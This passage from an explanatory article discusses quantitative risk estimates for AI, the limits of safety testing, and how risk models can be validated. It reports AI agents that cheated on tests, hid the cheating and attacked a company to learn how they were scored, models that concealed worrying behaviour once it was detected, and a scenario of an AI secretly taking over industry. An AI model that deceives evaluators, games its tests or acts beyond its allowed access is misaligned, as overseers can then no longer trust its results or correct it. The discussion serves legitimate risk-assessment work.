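The evidence for the second step is growing. Collman and colleagues note that researchers who detected worrying behaviour in a model have sometimes found that the model also tried to conceal it. They infer that a dangerous ability may be detectable only for a short time before models learn to hide it. The agents in the Hugging Face incident covered up cheating, according to Breakthrough Journal, and attacked a company apparently to learn how their test was scored. The magazine attributes this to training that had rewarded undetected cheating, and says there is little evidence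 that the agents acted of their own volition. A test score is misleading whether a model cheats from habit or as part of a plan.

The argument also implies that testing has limits. As in the earlier calculation for Anthropic's tests, a clean result is weak evidence if a dangerous model could also pass, and more tests of the same kind wouldn't help. The developer would need evidence that doesn't depend on the model's cooperation, such as proof that the computers running the model can't reach anything important.

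Using AI to produce risk estimates can also make them less reliable. SaferAI's researchers used a language model to estimate most of AI's effects on cyberattacks, and Anthropic used a model to search its contractors' transcripts for signs of misuse. Jackson and colleagues warn that as models get better at recognising evaluations, such estimates may become more vulnerable to systematic bias or to models with aims of their own. Specialists can check a sample of the answers, but checking all of them would remove the advantage of using a model.

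Collman and colleagues still want developers to publish estimates of the total risk, the chance that a test misses a dangerous ability, the reliability of the safeguards, and the remaining risk the company will accept. They expect honest figures to be alarmingly high, but someone more optimistic about AI could make the same request hoping to show that they are low. The possibility of deception is a reason to widen the risk estimate and raise its upper end, since leaving deception out amounts to giving it a probability of zero.

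### The case against scenarios alone

Critics of quantification sometimes recommend that developers describe how a catastrophe could happen without attaching numbers. This avoids false precision, but it creates other problems, such as how to decide which scenario to work on first.

A Breakthrough Journal article is sceptical of p(doom), a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe such as human extinction. It argues that people should examine the pathways to catastrophe and the assumptions behind seemingly precise figures. In a 2025 study of extinction scenarios, the RAND Corporation ruled out extinction through nuclear war because there are too few usable warheads, but considered it plausible that AI could cause extinction by secretly producing potent greenhouse gases. The article asks why an AI system that could secretly take over so much industry couldn't also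 make more warheads.

That is a good criticism of a scenario, and it requires no probabilities. But the writers also argue that people have paid too much attention to far-fetched extinction scenarios and too little to the "far more obvious" risks of human misuse. That ranking depends partly on which dangers are more likely. A reader who disagrees can't tell whether the writers think misuse is twice as likely as extinction or 10,000 times as likely, although the two views would justify very different budgets.

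Leaving out numbers can also hide what people disagree about. *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, a post from SaferAI, describes a typical conversation about whether safeguards are adequate. One person points to a scenario that could kill more than a million people. The other puts its probability at about 5% with the safeguards in place, and finds this acceptable because the figure would be hard to reduce and inaction seems at least as risky. Until someone mentions the 5%, they can't tell whether they disagree about the size of the risk or about how much risk to accept. The post argues that every capability threshold implies a judgment on both, so critics have nothing to dispute when a developer doesn't justify the threshold.

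Vague words are also hard to prove wrong. Suppose a company forecasts a 5% chance each quarter that one of its agents will break into an outside system during a test, and this happens in three of the next four quarters. If the forecast were right and the quarters independent, the chance of break-ins in at least three quarters would be only about 1 in 2,000, so the company would have to admit that its estimate was too low. If it had only described the risk as "low", it could keep using that description.

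Scenarios can also mislead because each added detail makes them more convincing but less likely, as in the earlier sequence of five steps. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps corrects that impression, but this requires a probability for each step.

### What the experts could not settle about validation

The best reply to all the objections would be a record of accurate predictions. Insurers can compare a model of flood risk with records of floods. Jackson and colleagues explain that AI risk models can't be tested this way because the catastrophes they describe haven't happened, and the models are meant to prevent them. The 22 experts at their workshop did not resolve which standards of validation would be both achievable and good enough to justify using the models.

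Even for cyberattacks, the records are hard to use. Reported damage varies widely between sources, and databases of software flaws typically don't record whether AI helped someone exploit them. As criminals use AI for more of their work, researchers will also find it increasingly hard to observe what the same criminals could do without it, and may have to measure uplift in experiments with recruited participants.

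One partial check the experts identified is to test a single component, as Hong and colleagues did in a laboratory trial of novices' ability to make a virus. Before adding the result to the risk model, researchers can compare it with the model's prediction. This can expose a bad estimate for one step, but the model may still omit the most important step even if its estimates for several others are accurate.

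Other checks test how the model itself behaves when its inputs change. If a large change in one input hardly affects the total, an error in that input matters less. The model's structure is at least coherent if the inputs keep the same order of importance when different experts supply the estimates. But a coherent model can still be wrong, as Jackson and colleagues acknowledge. For example, the square root in the Reactor Safety Study would have given the same answer every time.

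Workshop participants also wanted analysts to keep a register of every assumption, with the evidence for it and their confidence in it, to show which assumptions a new event has undermined. Participants did not agree on how often to update risk models. They generally agreed that new evidence, such as a much more capable AI model or a new kind of attack, should trigger an update, and that a fixed schedule alone would be too slow when things change quickly. The incident at Hugging Face would be such a trigger, because any risk model that assumed test agents were isolated from one another now needs a new estimate.
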